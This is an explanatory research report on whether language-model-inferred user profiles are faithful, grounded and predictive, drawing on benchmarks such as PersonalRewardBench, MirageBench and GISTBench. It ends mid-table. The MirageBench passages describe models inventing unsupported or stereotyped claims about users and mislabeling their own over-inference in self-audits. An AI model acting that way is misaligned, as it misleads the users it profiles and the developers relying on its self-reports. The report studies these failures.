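# Testing whether inferred user profiles are faithful to the user rather than merely plausible

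## What an inferred profile is, and what it means for one to be accurate

An inferred user profile is a short description of what a person prefers, and often why, that a language model writes after reading a record of that person's choices. This record, or choice history, usually consists of comparisons in which the person asked a chatbot for something, saw two answers and picked one. Developers use profiles to personalize chatbots. A system can use a profile to predict which of two new answers the person would like better, or to write answers that fit the description.

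Such profiles are easy to read and believe. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) includes one in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash describes a research volunteer as "a pragmatic and direct individual who values clear, concise, and immediately actionable information". This may well be right, but it would also fit many other people, and a reader can't tell from the wording whether it is a correct description or a fluent guess. Researchers have several ways to find out, but they measure different things, so it helps to define the terms first.

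### From choices to a profile to a prediction

Inferring a profile starts with a person choosing between two answers, a and b, to a request q. In the notation of Ryan and colleagues, each person u has a reward function R_u, which assigns a value to every possible answer to q. Researchers observe only the choice, not R_u, and they take a choice of a to mean that R_u(q, a) > R_u(q, b). The choice shows which answer the person valued more, but not why.

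Next, a language model reads this person's available pairs, often only 5 to 15, and writes the profile. The instruction can be very plain. In the basic version behind SynthesizeMe, a method for personalizing the models that score answers, the language model is told to write a concise account of the person's preferences and "anything we might know about them". The second part of that instruction leaves a lot of room to guess.

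A second model then reads the profile and scores new answers. It may be a reward model, which estimates how much a given person would prefer each answer. It may also be an LLM judge, a general-purpose language model that is given the profile and two answers and asked which one the described person would prefer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested LLM judges without any profile and found that OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human verdicts more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. But when the order of two very similar answers was swapped, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases. A wrong forecast can therefore come from the judge as well as from the profile.

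Some systems do all of this with one model. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model that takes the answers a person chose and rejected, generates a description of the person, turns the description into a weighted scoring rubric and uses the rubric to score each new answer.

Profiles can also steer what a chatbot writes. *POPI* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes personalization in general as two functions. The first, z = f(s), turns the signals s about a person into a summary z. The second, y = g(x, z), produces an answer y from a request x and the summary. Because z is ordinary text, a developer can infer it once and pass it to many different models, including commercial ones. Reusing the summary saves computation, but it assumes that the person's preferences stay fairly stable, and a mistake in the summary can affect every later answer.

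### Two sources of choices

Much of the evidence about profiles comes from two collections of human choices. The first is Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in April 2023. A visitor types any request, receives answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes that the left is better, the right is better, they tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names after the vote. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that the site had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users by January 2024. That is fewer than three votes per user on average, too few to write a profile from, let alone to test one.

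A "user" here may not be one person. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) notes that the site derives its voter identifier from the network address a vote came from. Two people in one household could therefore appear as a single user, and one person who votes at home and at work could appear as two.

The second collection, PRISM, has far better information about each person. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Participants first described their values and what they wanted from an AI system. Then they opened conversations on topics they chose, saw up to four answers to the first message, and rated each answer on a slider that recorded a score from 1 to 100 without displaying it. Afterwards they rated how much various reasons had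 mattered to their choice. Kirk and colleagues instructed the models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer, so a preference for short answers would be hard to detect in this data.

Ryan and colleagues built a benchmark, PersonalRewardBench, from both collections. They kept users with at least five pairs, dropped requests on which reasonable people would hardly disagree, and removed pairs on which five language models all agreed. This left 1,338 pairs from 131 users in Arena, which started with 33,000 conversations from 13,383 users, and 16,705 pairs from about 720 users in PRISM. The benchmark sorts each person's conversations by date and reserves the last 30% as held-out choices, which are real choices that the model does not see when it writes the profile.

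The benchmark has few choices per user, which limits what it can show about an individual. The median Arena user has seven pairs, which leaves about two held-out choices. The median PRISM user has 22, but they come from only five conversations, because four rated answers to a single message yield six pairs. Accuracy figures from this benchmark are therefore meaningful only when researchers pool them over many people. They also apply only to contested choices, because the filters removed the easy ones.

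### Three profiles that fit the same choices

An invented case will serve as a running example. A person asks a chatbot five questions, such as which laptop to buy or whether to repaint a damp wall, and compares two answers each time. In all five comparisons the person picks the answer that is shorter, more decisive and laid out as a list. Three profiles result:

- Profile A says that the person values brevity.
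- Profile B says that the person wants decisive advice.
- Profile C says that the person likes a clear layout.

All three profiles account for the five choices, but they have different implications for a sixth. Suppose both new answers are in plain prose, but one is short and noncommittal while the other is long and ends in a firm recommendation. Profile A implies that the user will choose the short answer, Profile B implies the long one, and Profile C gives no guidance. The five original choices cannot show which profile is accurate, because the three features always appeared together in those answers.

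Real data have the same difficulty, which Ryan and colleagues call preference attribution. *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. When asked what to eat tonight, one model answers "Pizza!" and another answers "Go eat steak". A person may prefer the first answer because they like vegetarian food, enthusiasm or brevity.

### Five properties that pass for accuracy

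A profile is *plausible* if it reads as a believable account of a person who would make these choices. Balepur and colleagues had three doctoral students rate profiles for plausibility by judging whether such a user is likely to exist. A profile can easily meet this standard with invented content. For example, one sample profile in Ryan and colleagues' prompts describes "Alex", who is 30 years old and devoted to spiritual growth. Choices between chatbot answers are very unlikely to have revealed a name or an age.

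The Alex profile is not *grounded*. A profile is grounded only if something in the choice history or another record supports each claim. *GISTBench* (Fostiropoulos, Azhar and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for interests inferred from people's activity on video and shopping sites, counts an interest as grounded only if enough recorded actions support it, for instance three videos on the subject that the person watched at length. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) sorts claims into four classes: those that restate what the user revealed, those that go one common-sense step further, those that rest on a stereotype and those with no basis at all. It accepts the first two. A claim in either of the other classes is ungrounded and counts against the model even if it happens to be true of the person, because what the user revealed doesn't justify it.

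Profiles A, B and C are all grounded in the five choices, but the person they describe might still reject one of them. They might respond to Profile C, for example, by saying that they find lists choppy and put up with them because the advice was good. A profile is *endorsed* if the person it describes accepts it as accurate.

People readily endorse claims that hold for nearly everyone. When PRISM's participants were asked how important it is that a model be factual, fluent and helpful, their average ratings were between 86 and 89 out of 100. Most of them would presumably accept the profile "you value factual and helpful answers", but it wouldn't help distinguish one participant's choices from another's. Kirk and colleagues also found only weak correlations between the preferences that participants stated in the survey and the reasons they later gave for particular choices. They suggest that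 features of the conversations, the models or the task may partly explain the gap. Even so, the general descriptions people accept of themselves may be a poor guide to which of two answers they will choose.

A *predictive* profile improves forecasts of the person's new choices, and the improvement has to hold against two baselines. Let acc(p) be the share of a person's held-out choices that a judge forecasts correctly after reading profile p. The profile is predictive if

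acc(own profile) > acc(no profile) and acc(own profile) > acc(foil profile),

where a foil profile describes someone else or is generic. The second condition matters because any sensible description of a chatbot user may help a judge a little, simply by reminding it of what people tend to like. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) applies the same logic to numerical models of preference. It scores each user's held-out pairs with a model fitted to that user, with one fitted to the whole population and with one fitted to another user chosen at random, and it takes the gap between the first and the last as the gain from personalization.

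A profile can predict a person's choices well without being *faithful*, which means stating the preferences that drive those choices. Faithfulness is what people usually mean when they call a profile accurate. Suppose the person in the example cares only about decisive advice. Profile A ("values brevity") is then wrong, but it will still predict the person's choices well if the short answers in the new comparisons also tend to be the decisive ones. It will fail when short answers are not decisive, for example when a developer reads the profile and shortens every answer by cutting the recommendation.

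These properties overlap, but having one doesn't guarantee the others. A user may not endorse a faithful profile, because people can be mistaken or embarrassed about their own reasons. A faithful profile may also predict little if the new comparisons never involve the preference it describes.

### Faithful to a person or to a model

The word "faithful" has an older use in explainable AI, the field that tries to make the decisions of AI systems understandable. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. An inferred profile differs from these explanations in that it explains a person's choices rather than a model's computation.

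A profile can be faithful in one sense and not the other. If an LLM judge reads Profile A and then scores every new answer by its length, Profile A faithfully explains the judge's verdicts but is still a false account of a user who wanted decisive advice. Sun and colleagues use "faithful" in a third sense, to describe a claim that the evidence justifies, which this report calls groundedness.

Some of Jacovi and Goldberg's points still apply to profiles. One is that a useful explanation is not necessarily faithful. They imagine a system that explains a model's decisions by highlighting words in the input. The system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. People who use it make better decisions because they learn to trust the model when the highlights look sensible, but the highlights reveal nothing about how the model works.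 Similarly, a profile can improve forecasts and still be wrong about the user's reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which suits profiles that mix true and false claims.

Their rule excluding human judgement from tests of faithfulness applies less well to profiles. They reason that people who already understood the model would not need an explanation of it. But the person a profile describes has at least some claim to know why they made their choices, though how far that claim holds is an empirical question. Researchers cannot directly observe the process behind either a model's outputs or a person's choices. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that for AI models, researchers rely on proxies whose conclusions vary from task to task, and that how to validate those proxies is still an open problem.

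### When a profile only rationalizes

A profile is a *post-hoc rationalization* if it accounts for the choices it was written from but carries no information about the person's new choices. This can be tested. A judge who reads such a profile should be able to recover the original choices, but should predict held-out choices no better than a judge given no profile or a foil.

A capable model can easily pass the first half. Balepur and colleagues gave language models a request with two answers, one of which people had preferred, and asked them to describe a user who would prefer the first answer and, separately, a user who would prefer the second. GPT-4o then judged which answer each described user would pick. For the largest model tested, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o picked the intended answer 91% of the time, and the descriptions written for the unpopular answers did only slightly worse.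 The users were hypothetical, so the study doesn't show that a model was wrong about any real person. It does show that a model can justify a choice and its opposite almost equally well, so a good fit to past choices is very weak evidence that a profile is accurate.

The second half of the test is hard to apply. Two held-out choices are too few to show that a particular profile carries no information, so how often profiles are rationalizations can only be estimated across groups of them. A null result may also occur because the judge uses a good profile poorly, or because the relevant preference didn't matter in the new comparisons.

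Researchers can test a profile in five ways. They can audit it by checking whether the person's record supports each claim, or run a user study to ask whether the person described accepts it. They can alter the choice history, or swap in someone else's, to see whether the profile depends on the choices it is supposed to explain. They can repeat the inference to see whether the same person's choices yield the same profile. Finally, they can use the profile to predict held-out choices and see whether it provides information about this person that they wouldn't get from a stranger's profile or from having no profile at all.

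## Why a few choices fit many different profiles

In practice, a short choice history fits many profiles, so a profile that accounts for the choices can still be wrong and needs further tests. Some profiles fit by luck, because a model can consider far more possible reasons than the person has made choices. Others fit because features of answers tend to occur together, as brevity, decisiveness and a list layout did in the running example.

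### How many reasons fit by luck

Suppose a model considers M possible reasons for a person's choices, such as "prefers answers with examples" or "prefers a formal tone", and none of them has anything to do with how this person chooses. Suppose also that each reason favours one of the two answers in every pair. An irrelevant reason then matches any one choice with probability 1/2, like a coin toss, and matches n independent choices with probability 1/2^n. The expected number of irrelevant reasons that match all n choices is

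M / 2^n.

With M = 200, this gives about 6.3 reasons at n = 5 and 0.2 at n = 10. Five choices is realistic, because the median Arena user in Ryan and colleagues' benchmark has about that many left once the held-out choices are removed.

Requiring a perfect fit is too strict, though, because people are not perfectly consistent. Someone who follows their real reason 80% of the time has only an 11% chance of following it in ten choices out of ten, so a model that insisted on a perfect fit would usually discard the true reason. If the model allows one exception, there are n + 1 ways for a reason to pass: it can match every choice, or miss any one of the n. The expected number of irrelevant reasons that pass is then

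M(n + 1) / 2^n,

which is 37.5 at n = 5 and 2.1 at n = 10.

Many reasons also apply to only some pairs. For example, a preference for code examples doesn't matter when the question is about a damp wall. If each reason applies to a given pair half the time, a choice contradicts an irrelevant reason only a quarter of the time, and on average M × 0.75^n irrelevant reasons remain consistent with all n choices.

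| Choices | Match every choice | Match with at most one exception | Apply to half the pairs, no contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.3 | 37.5 | 47.5 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 11.3 |
| 15 | 0.006 | 0.1 | 2.7 |

*Expected number of irrelevant reasons, out of 200, that fit a choice history.*

Lucky fits become rare as the history grows, but the number of pairs can overstate how much evidence the history contains. For example, the six pairs from a PRISM message with four rated answers all come from a single ranking. An irrelevant reason that orders the four answers at random matches the person's ranking with probability 1/24, whereas it would match six independent choices with probability 1/64.

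A pool of 200 reasons is not unusually large. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method in which a language model looks at pairs of answers, proposes principles that would explain each choice, and keeps the principles that best reproduce the choices overall. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) ran this method with 400 candidate principles per dataset, then merged similar ones to leave 100. Because the model writes each candidate to explain a choice it has already seen, the candidate needs to match only the other n − 1 choices by chance, which doubles the expected number of perfect fits.

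Clifford and colleagues' results include a clear case of principles that fit by luck. They used DeepSeek v3.1 to explain 520 human choices from AlpacaEval, a collection of comparisons between answers to instructions, and selected the 30 principles that together best reproduced those choices. The median principle applied to only 0.4% of the pairs, or about two of them. Where they applied, the principles were right 88% of the time on average, and at least half made no errors. On new pairs the average fell to 59%. This was the largest drop among 18 combinations of model and dataset, and in a few combinations the principles stayed accurate on new pairs. The choices came from several people, so this is evidence about the method and not about any individual's profile.

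Findeis and colleagues applied their method to two individual Arena users with different preferences, who had made 9 and 12 choices, and generated three principles for each. The principles helped a language model reproduce the choices of the user they came from, but didn't transfer to the other user. Findeis and colleagues conclude that the principles captured individual differences. That may be true, but there were too few choices to set any aside for testing, and luck could produce the same pattern. In a pool of 200 irrelevant reasons, about four would match at least eight of nine choices by chance, and about four would match at least ten of twelve. Those reasons wouldn't transfer to another user either.

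A language model doesn't pick at random among the reasons in the counting argument, because its training on text about people lets it favour common ones. This helps, but it means some of the profile's content comes from training rather than from the user's choices. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two reasons after seeing the choices equal the prior odds multiplied by how much more probable the choices are under one reason than under the other. If the choices are equally probable under both, the odds don't change. The profile then reflects what the model learned about people in general, which may be a sensible guess but would be the same for a stranger.

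### Reasons that go together

More choices will rule out most reasons that fit only by chance, but they won't necessarily separate reasons that favour the same answers. In the running example, if the short answer were always also the decisive one and the one with the list, Profile A (brevity), Profile B (decisive advice) and Profile C (clear layout) would fit 500 choices as well as they fit five.

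*Identifiable Preference Types and Optimal Menu-Choice Experiments* (2026) gives the general condition. It treats an experiment as a series of menus, each a set of options from which a person picks one. The experiment can distinguish two preferences only if they would lead to different choices on at least one menu. A pair of answers is a menu with two options, so the history can distinguish two profiles only if it contains a pair for which they predict different choices.

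Pairs in which brevity and decisiveness favour different answers may be scarce. Let d be their share of all pairs. The probability that a history of n pairs contains none of them is (1 − d)^n. If d is 10%, this is 59% for five choices and 35% for ten, and it takes 29 choices to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If d is zero, no number of choices can distinguish the two preferences. A single informative pair would hardly be enough to tell which preference the user has, since people sometimes choose against their usual preference.

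Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, frame the problem as one of causal inference. The effects of several features can be separated only if every combination of those features has some chance of occurring. Completeness and conciseness are hard to separate, for instance, because complete answers are usually longer. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the effect of such correlations with simulated choices, so that they knew the true preference. They simulated the choices with a rule that weighted each answer's existing scores for truthfulness (1/4) and instruction-following (3/4). They then trained reward models on sets of answer pairs in which the two scores were correlated to different degrees.

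When the two features had a correlation of 0.6 in training, close to the 0.63 in the full dataset, the reward model predicted 67.8% of choices on new pairs of the same kind, but only 59.7% on pairs where the correlation was negative. Raising the training correlation to 0.9 barely changed accuracy on the first kind of pair, at 67.6%, but reduced it to 57.8% on the second. A test on ordinary new pairs could therefore miss most of the loss in accuracy. The correlation was never perfect, so unlimited data would in principle have separated the two features. The study shows how correlated reasons mislead a model, but it involved no written profiles, so it doesn't measure how often this happens when a model writes them.

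More data of the same kind may not help much. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) found that, in simulated robot tasks, standard methods soon stopped improving as the number of comparisons grew. The additional comparisons mostly reinforced the models' reliance on features that correlated with the real reasons for the preferences.

How people use chatbots creates further correlations. Arena users write their own requests, so a person's interests affect both the answers they see and the ones they like. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who tend to ask about specialist topics and both receive and prefer technical answers. A profile that says such a person likes jargon might be wrong about the recipes they ask for at home. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *EpiPersona* that a choice reflects both a person's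 stable traits and the particular situation. Someone may pick the short answer because they are in a hurry, and a model given only the pair can't distinguish this from a lasting preference for short answers.

Very different explanations can predict real preference data equally well. Clifford and colleagues had DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o-mini each write principles to explain the same choices from PRISM. DeepSeek's list included showing understanding of the user's concern and attending to personal relationships, while GPT-4o-mini's included inviting the user to elaborate and giving practical advice on cash flow. When a language model used the lists to predict new choices, it was right 65.7% of the time with DeepSeek's list and 66.0% with GPT-4o-mini's. Clifford and colleagues selected this example because the scores were close, so it doesn't show how common such ties are. It also concerns a whole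 population, whose members may well have different reasons. But it does show that more than one explanation can yield good predictions. Findeis and colleagues make the same point about their own method, and their software warns users that its principles may not be people's actual reasons.

### Explaining both the chosen and the rejected answer

In the study described earlier, Balepur and colleagues had models describe one hypothetical user who would prefer the chosen answer and another who would prefer the rejected one, and they call these descriptions personas. They sampled 300 pairs from each of four datasets, which contained advice questions, questions from Reddit, conversations with an assistant, and memory aids for learning vocabulary. Nine models, three each from the Claude, GPT and Llama families, saw five worked examples and then wrote a one-sentence persona for each user. For the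 rejected answer's persona, the researchers reversed the labels. They told the models to infer general characteristics and not to repeat details from the answers.

In the advice questions, the personas for chosen answers often included words such as "meticulous" and "multiple", while those for rejected answers included "to-the-point" and "concise". The chosen answers were longer on average. A model can describe someone who picks the long answer as thorough, or as direct if the labels are reversed.

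A persona counted as accurate if GPT-4o, as judge, picked the answer that the persona was written to explain. Three doctoral students repeated 100 of these judgements and agreed with GPT-4o 90% of the time. For Llama 3.1 405B, whose personas reached 91% accuracy, accuracy differed by only six percentage points between personas for chosen answers and personas for rejected ones. Some of the other models had larger gaps. Accuracy was lowest on the memory aids.

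Even the six-point gap may not come entirely from the personas. Clifford and colleagues note that an LLM judge can fall back on its own preferences when the written criteria are vague. If GPT-4o tends to prefer the same answers as most people, this would help weak personas for chosen answers and hurt those for rejected ones.

Balepur and colleagues then had GPT-4o judge which of the two kinds of persona was of higher quality. A persona won only if GPT-4o picked it in both presentation orders. On three of the datasets, the win rates were similar, differing by 0.1 on average. On the advice questions, the personas for chosen answers had a win rate 0.3 higher.

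The human ratings were similar. The three students rated 80 personas from Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o, all for the advice questions. They found the personas for chosen and rejected answers about equally plausible, but thought those for rejected answers described somewhat fewer people. They agreed only moderately on how many people a persona would fit.

The personas could also change which answer a model preferred. Balepur and colleagues asked models to pick between the chosen and rejected answers, then showed them both personas and asked again. Models that had first picked the chosen answer changed their pick 36% of the time, and those that had first picked the rejected answer changed it 49% of the time.

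Passing the accuracy test is therefore very weak evidence about the person who made the choice. With a gap of six points, a persona written from the real labels is only about 1.07 times as likely to pass as one written from reversed labels. If an observer thinks the model was equally likely to have seen the real or the reversed labels, learning that the persona passed should raise the observer's probability for the real labels from 50% to only about 52%.

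A result like this follows from the counting argument, because half of all irrelevant reasons fit any single choice and the other half fit the opposite choice. A longer history doesn't remove this symmetry by itself. If "likes detail" fits ten choices, "likes brevity" fits the same ten with the labels reversed. The symmetry breaks only when one of the opposites is implausible, such as a preference for false answers over true ones. Balepur and colleagues filtered out many answers of this sort because the personas written for them described users who were unethical or liked to mislead others. Their result therefore applies mainly to pairs in which both answers are acceptable, which are also the pairs where personalization is most useful. They gave the models only one pair at a time, and flipping the labels of a real user's whole history is a separate and harder test.

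These results are consistent with the aim of Balepur and colleagues, who were looking for possible users rather than the actual one. They say that they lack ground truth because many personas can explain the same preference. The near-symmetry is useful to them because it suggests that people can have valid reasons for liking an unpopular answer. They wanted to train a chatbot to adapt to many kinds of user, and for this a persona only has to describe someone who could exist. Eight students wrote 144 personas of their own and found that a model trained in this way adapted to those personas better than one without such training, clearly on the advice questions and slightly on the assistant conversations. Balepur and colleagues also acknowledge that one pair is very little evidence, and suggest that in specialized fields researchers may need to ask people for their reasons.

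### What would narrow the possibilities

The uncertainty comes partly from how researchers collect choices, so they can reduce it by collecting them differently. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend controlling the features of the answers instead of recording whatever comparisons users happen to make. In the running example, a researcher could offer a short, noncommittal answer and a long, decisive one. A few pairs like this would do more to separate Profile A from Profile B than many pairs in which the short answer is also the decisive one. But the researcher first has to think of both possible reasons for the user's choices, and a third reason that nobody considered could still account for the results.

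Ties can help as well. If two answers differ greatly in length and a person likes them equally, length probably doesn't matter much to that person. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) uses this idea to train models on preferences, selecting the ties that most affect how much a model relies on misleading features. A forced choice hides ties, because the person has to pick one answer even if they have no preference.

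Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that the same forced-choice votes can fit many explanations of why people disagree. Suppose 60% of anonymous voters choose the first of two answers. Perhaps 60% consistently prefer it and 40% consistently prefer the other, or perhaps every voter is wavering and picks the first answer 60% of the time. Some may have no preference at all. The votes show only the overall lean. Asking the same people again shows how much of the disagreement is stable, and letting them abstain shows how many have no clear preference. With both, researchers can recover all three quantities. This matters because a profile can describe a stable preference but not a random choice.

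*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that, in a standard statistical model of choice, comparisons between two options can't reveal how the values of different options vary together, but asking people to choose the best of three can.

Some preferences may be impossible to infer from pairwise comparisons, however many pairs a person judges. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, study people's preferences about rules for automated decisions, such as whom to save in an emergency. Someone may want a rule to avoid harming one group disproportionately. Which decision this favours in one case depends on what the rule does in all the others, so an isolated comparison can't capture the preference. Flanigan and Si prove that comparisons of single cases cannot detect the most strongly interdependent priorities at all, even if the researcher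 knows they might exist. Chatbot users could have similar preferences. For example, a person may want equally critical answers about rival political parties, and no single pair of answers about one party would show this.

Flanigan and Si also consider people whose priorities conflict. Forcing them to choose may produce an arbitrary answer, which a model could mistake for a preference. In simulations, letting people say they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences. Flanigan and Si also propose asking people to state their priorities directly and using those statements to interpret their choices. This could rule out many profiles that fit the choices equally well, if people can describe their priorities accurately.

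## Audits that check each claim against the user's record

An audit checks each claim in a profile against the record the profile came from, to test whether the profile is grounded in that record. It is one of the easier ways to check a profile because it requires neither the user's help nor any new choices from them.

The auditor first splits the profile into separate claims. For each claim, the auditor looks for evidence in the record, or checks the evidence that the model cited, and then labels the claim as supported or unsupported. The result is

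unsupported share = unsupported claims / all claims.

Suppose a model read the five choices in the running example and wrote the profile "A busy engineer who wants short, decisive answers." This profile contains four claims. All five choices support "short" and "decisive", but nothing in them supports "busy" or "engineer", so the unsupported share is 50%.

The figure depends on the auditor's rules, so rates from audits with different rules are hard to compare. The figure would be 67% if the auditor counted "short, decisive answers" as one claim, or 25% if the auditor instead accepted "busy" as a sensible inference from a preference for short answers.

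Auditors can also be too generous, because someone who looks for a connection between a claim and some evidence will often find one. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect. Its system infers attributes such as age and sex from a person's online posts and cites the posts behind each inference. Two people judged 100 sets of posts without knowing which sets the system had cited and which had been picked at random from the same user's posts. They found support in 85% of their judgements of cited sets, but also in 33% of their judgements of random ones. GPT-4o was stricter, finding support in 76% of cited sets and 18% of random ones. Judging only the cited sets would not have shown how easily irrelevant posts could pass.

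Checking a claim against a user's choice history requires a similar baseline. By the earlier counting argument, an irrelevant reason that applies to every pair will match about half of the user's choices by chance. If three of five choices fit a claim, that is almost no evidence for it.

### What models add to three facts

Sun and colleagues audited 12 models for over-inference, their term for claims about a user that go beyond the evidence. Their benchmark, MirageBench, contains 150 invented personas. Each persona has 15 attributes, such as an occupation, hobbies and a living situation, but the model sees only three statements from it. One persona mentions working as a software engineer in Seattle, enjoying a rock-climbing trip and having a cat that knocked over a coffee.

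The model then performs six tasks for this user, from choosing a birthday gift to describing the user's home. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the 12 models tested, extracts every claim about the user and sorts it into one of the four classes described earlier. For example, the claim that the software engineer loves rock climbing restates a fact. The claim that he or she lives in a modern, functional apartment relies on a stereotype about engineers, and the claim that he or she wants to meet someone equally adventurous has no basis. The over-inference rate is the share of claims that are stereotypes or have no basis.

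Across 143,616 claims, the rate ranged from 35% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to 49% for Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, with a mean of 42%. On average, 31% of a model's claims had no basis and 10.5% rested on a stereotype. Only 26% restated what the user had said.

| Task | Restates a fact | Reasonable inference | Stereotype | No basis | Over-inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the user's home | 15.0 | 27.2 | 19.8 | 38.0 | 57.8 |
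| Write a recommendation letter | 12.0 | 39.8 | 7.8 | 40.4 | 48.2 |
| Say what stresses the user most | 22.0 | 38.2 | 9.1 | 30.7 | 39.8 |
| Plan a weekend trip | 26.0 | 35.3 | 10.2 | 28.5 | 38.7 |
| Write a dating profile | 34.0 | 37.5 | 4.5 | 24.0 | 28.5 |
| Choose a birthday gift | 40.0 | 32.9 | 8.8 | 18.3 | 27.0 |

*Share of claims in each class, in %, pooled over the 12 models in MirageBench.*

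The task made more difference than the model. A gift can follow from a hobby the user mentioned, but three facts about work and leisure give almost no information about an apartment. Recommendation letters contained few stereotypes but the most invention, because such letters need specific achievements and the facts included none. The overall average therefore depends partly on which tasks Sun and colleagues chose. It would have been about 28% with only gifts and dating profiles, and about 53% with only homes and letters.

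Sun and colleagues checked the judge by having one person label 400 claims, 100 from each class, without seeing the judge's labels. The person and the judge agreed on whether a claim was acceptable in 95% of cases. The person rejected 14 of the 200 claims that the judge had accepted, and accepted 6 of the 200 that it had rejected. If those error rates hold for the full set, the true average is about four percentage points higher than the reported one. Because only one person labeled the claims, the check can't show whether other people would accept the same claims.

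Models did much better when Sun and colleagues gave them the same three facts and asked them only to list what they could reasonably infer. The judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of these claims incorrect. "Incorrect" may be a looser standard than over-inference, so these rates are not strictly comparable with those from the six tasks. Still, inferring a user profile is more like listing inferences than writing a dating profile, so the six-task rates may overstate how often models over-infer when they build user profiles.

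### Whether models can audit themselves

An outside judge costs money, so a developer might ask each model to label its own claims instead. Sun and colleagues tried this and found that the self-reports were a poor way to compare models. Qwen3-8B flagged 13% of its own claims as over-inferred, the lowest share of any model, yet it had the highest rate according to the judge. Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between self-reported and judged rates was −0.60, so models that reported less over-inference tended to have more according to the judge.

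The evidence for this pattern is weak. It comes from only twelve models in seven families, and the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from −0.90 to +0.06, so there may be no relationship. The correlation also depends heavily on two models, Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini. Without them, it weakens to about −0.33 in the published figures. Sun and colleagues suggest that models differ in how strictly they label their own claims, which would make the self-reported rates hard to compare across models even if each model were consistent.

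Self-reports were more useful for comparing answers from the same model. When one answer had an above-median rate of over-inference and another had a lower rate, the model's own labels ranked the two correctly 58% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. A developer could use these labels to decide which answers to check first.

Unsupported claims may also build up over time. In a pilot with two personas, Sun and colleagues had each model maintain a profile over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5 removed almost no inferred attributes, and its profiles grew from about 19 to 125. It kept "urban professional lifestyle" for one user even after that user described visiting a big city for the first time. The instructions encouraged some of this growth by requiring models to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them.

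### How far these rates apply to inferred profiles

MirageBench's personas are invented, and several of its tasks encourage guessing. For example, a model asked to describe an unknown apartment must either make unsupported claims or decline. The judge also counts claims implied by the request as fabricated. If a user asks for a weekend itinerary, the claim that they are planning a trip counts as fabricated because it isn't among the three facts.

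The models also start from stated facts instead of choices. A choice between two answers supports a claim about preferences less directly than "I went rock climbing" supports a claim about climbing, so over-inference could be more common in profiles inferred from choices. But a plain request for a factual profile could make it less common, as the list of inferences suggests.

The results are more favourable for records of real users. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, 2026) examined 2,050 entries that ChatGPT had stored in its memory about 80 people. Of these, 84% were directly grounded in the user's context, although 52% contained psychological insights about the user. ChatGPT builds these entries from what people disclose in conversation, which probably means that many of them require less guesswork than an apartment description does.

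### Interests inferred from behaviour

Fostiropoulos and colleagues at Meta built GISTBench, a benchmark that audits the profiles models infer from people's behavior. A model reads a list of items, such as videos, and the user's response to each. It then lists the user's interests and cites the items that support them.

An LLM judge first discards cited items that are irrelevant to the interest. For video histories, the remaining items must include at least two explicit positive signals (such as likes), three implicit ones (such as long views), or one explicit and two implicit. Too many skips or dislikes disqualify the interest. The model receives these rules in advance.

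In a worked example, a model infers an interest in NBA basketball highlights and cites four videos. The user liked one, shared one and watched two at length, so the interest passes. The model also infers an interest in Italian cooking, but the user watched two of the cited videos at length and skipped the other two. This interest fails because two long views are not enough.

A model could inflate its score by listing many versions of the same interest, so the benchmark sorts interests into 325 categories. Let G_c be the share of a model's interests in category c that pass. For each user,

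groundedness precision = sum of G_c / number of categories the model listed,

groundedness recall = sum of G_c / number of categories in which at least one tested model had an interest that passed.

Suppose a model lists interests in ten categories, and every interest passes in eight of them and none passes in the other two. If the tested models together find 20 valid categories, the model's precision is 80% and its recall is 40%. Low precision means the profile contains many unsupported interests, and low recall means it leaves out interests the record supports. MirageBench measures only unsupported claims, so a model that made one well-supported claim about each user would get a perfect score.

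A vague interest such as "entertainment" could pass easily, so GISTBench also measures specificity. A judge sees the interest and 50 items, up to five of which the model cited as evidence, and tries to pick out the cited ones. The score is the share of cited items that the judge finds, averaged over categories with at least one valid interest. If the model cited four items, random guessing would find 8% of them on average.

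Fostiropoulos and colleagues tested eight open-weight models on several public datasets and on synthetic users, each assembled from the shuffled histories of at least ten people with similar interests. They also tested the models on 593 real users who had reported their interests in a survey.

| Model | Precision / recall, synthetic users | Precision / recall, real users | Specificity, real users | Match with survey |
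|---|---|---|---|---|
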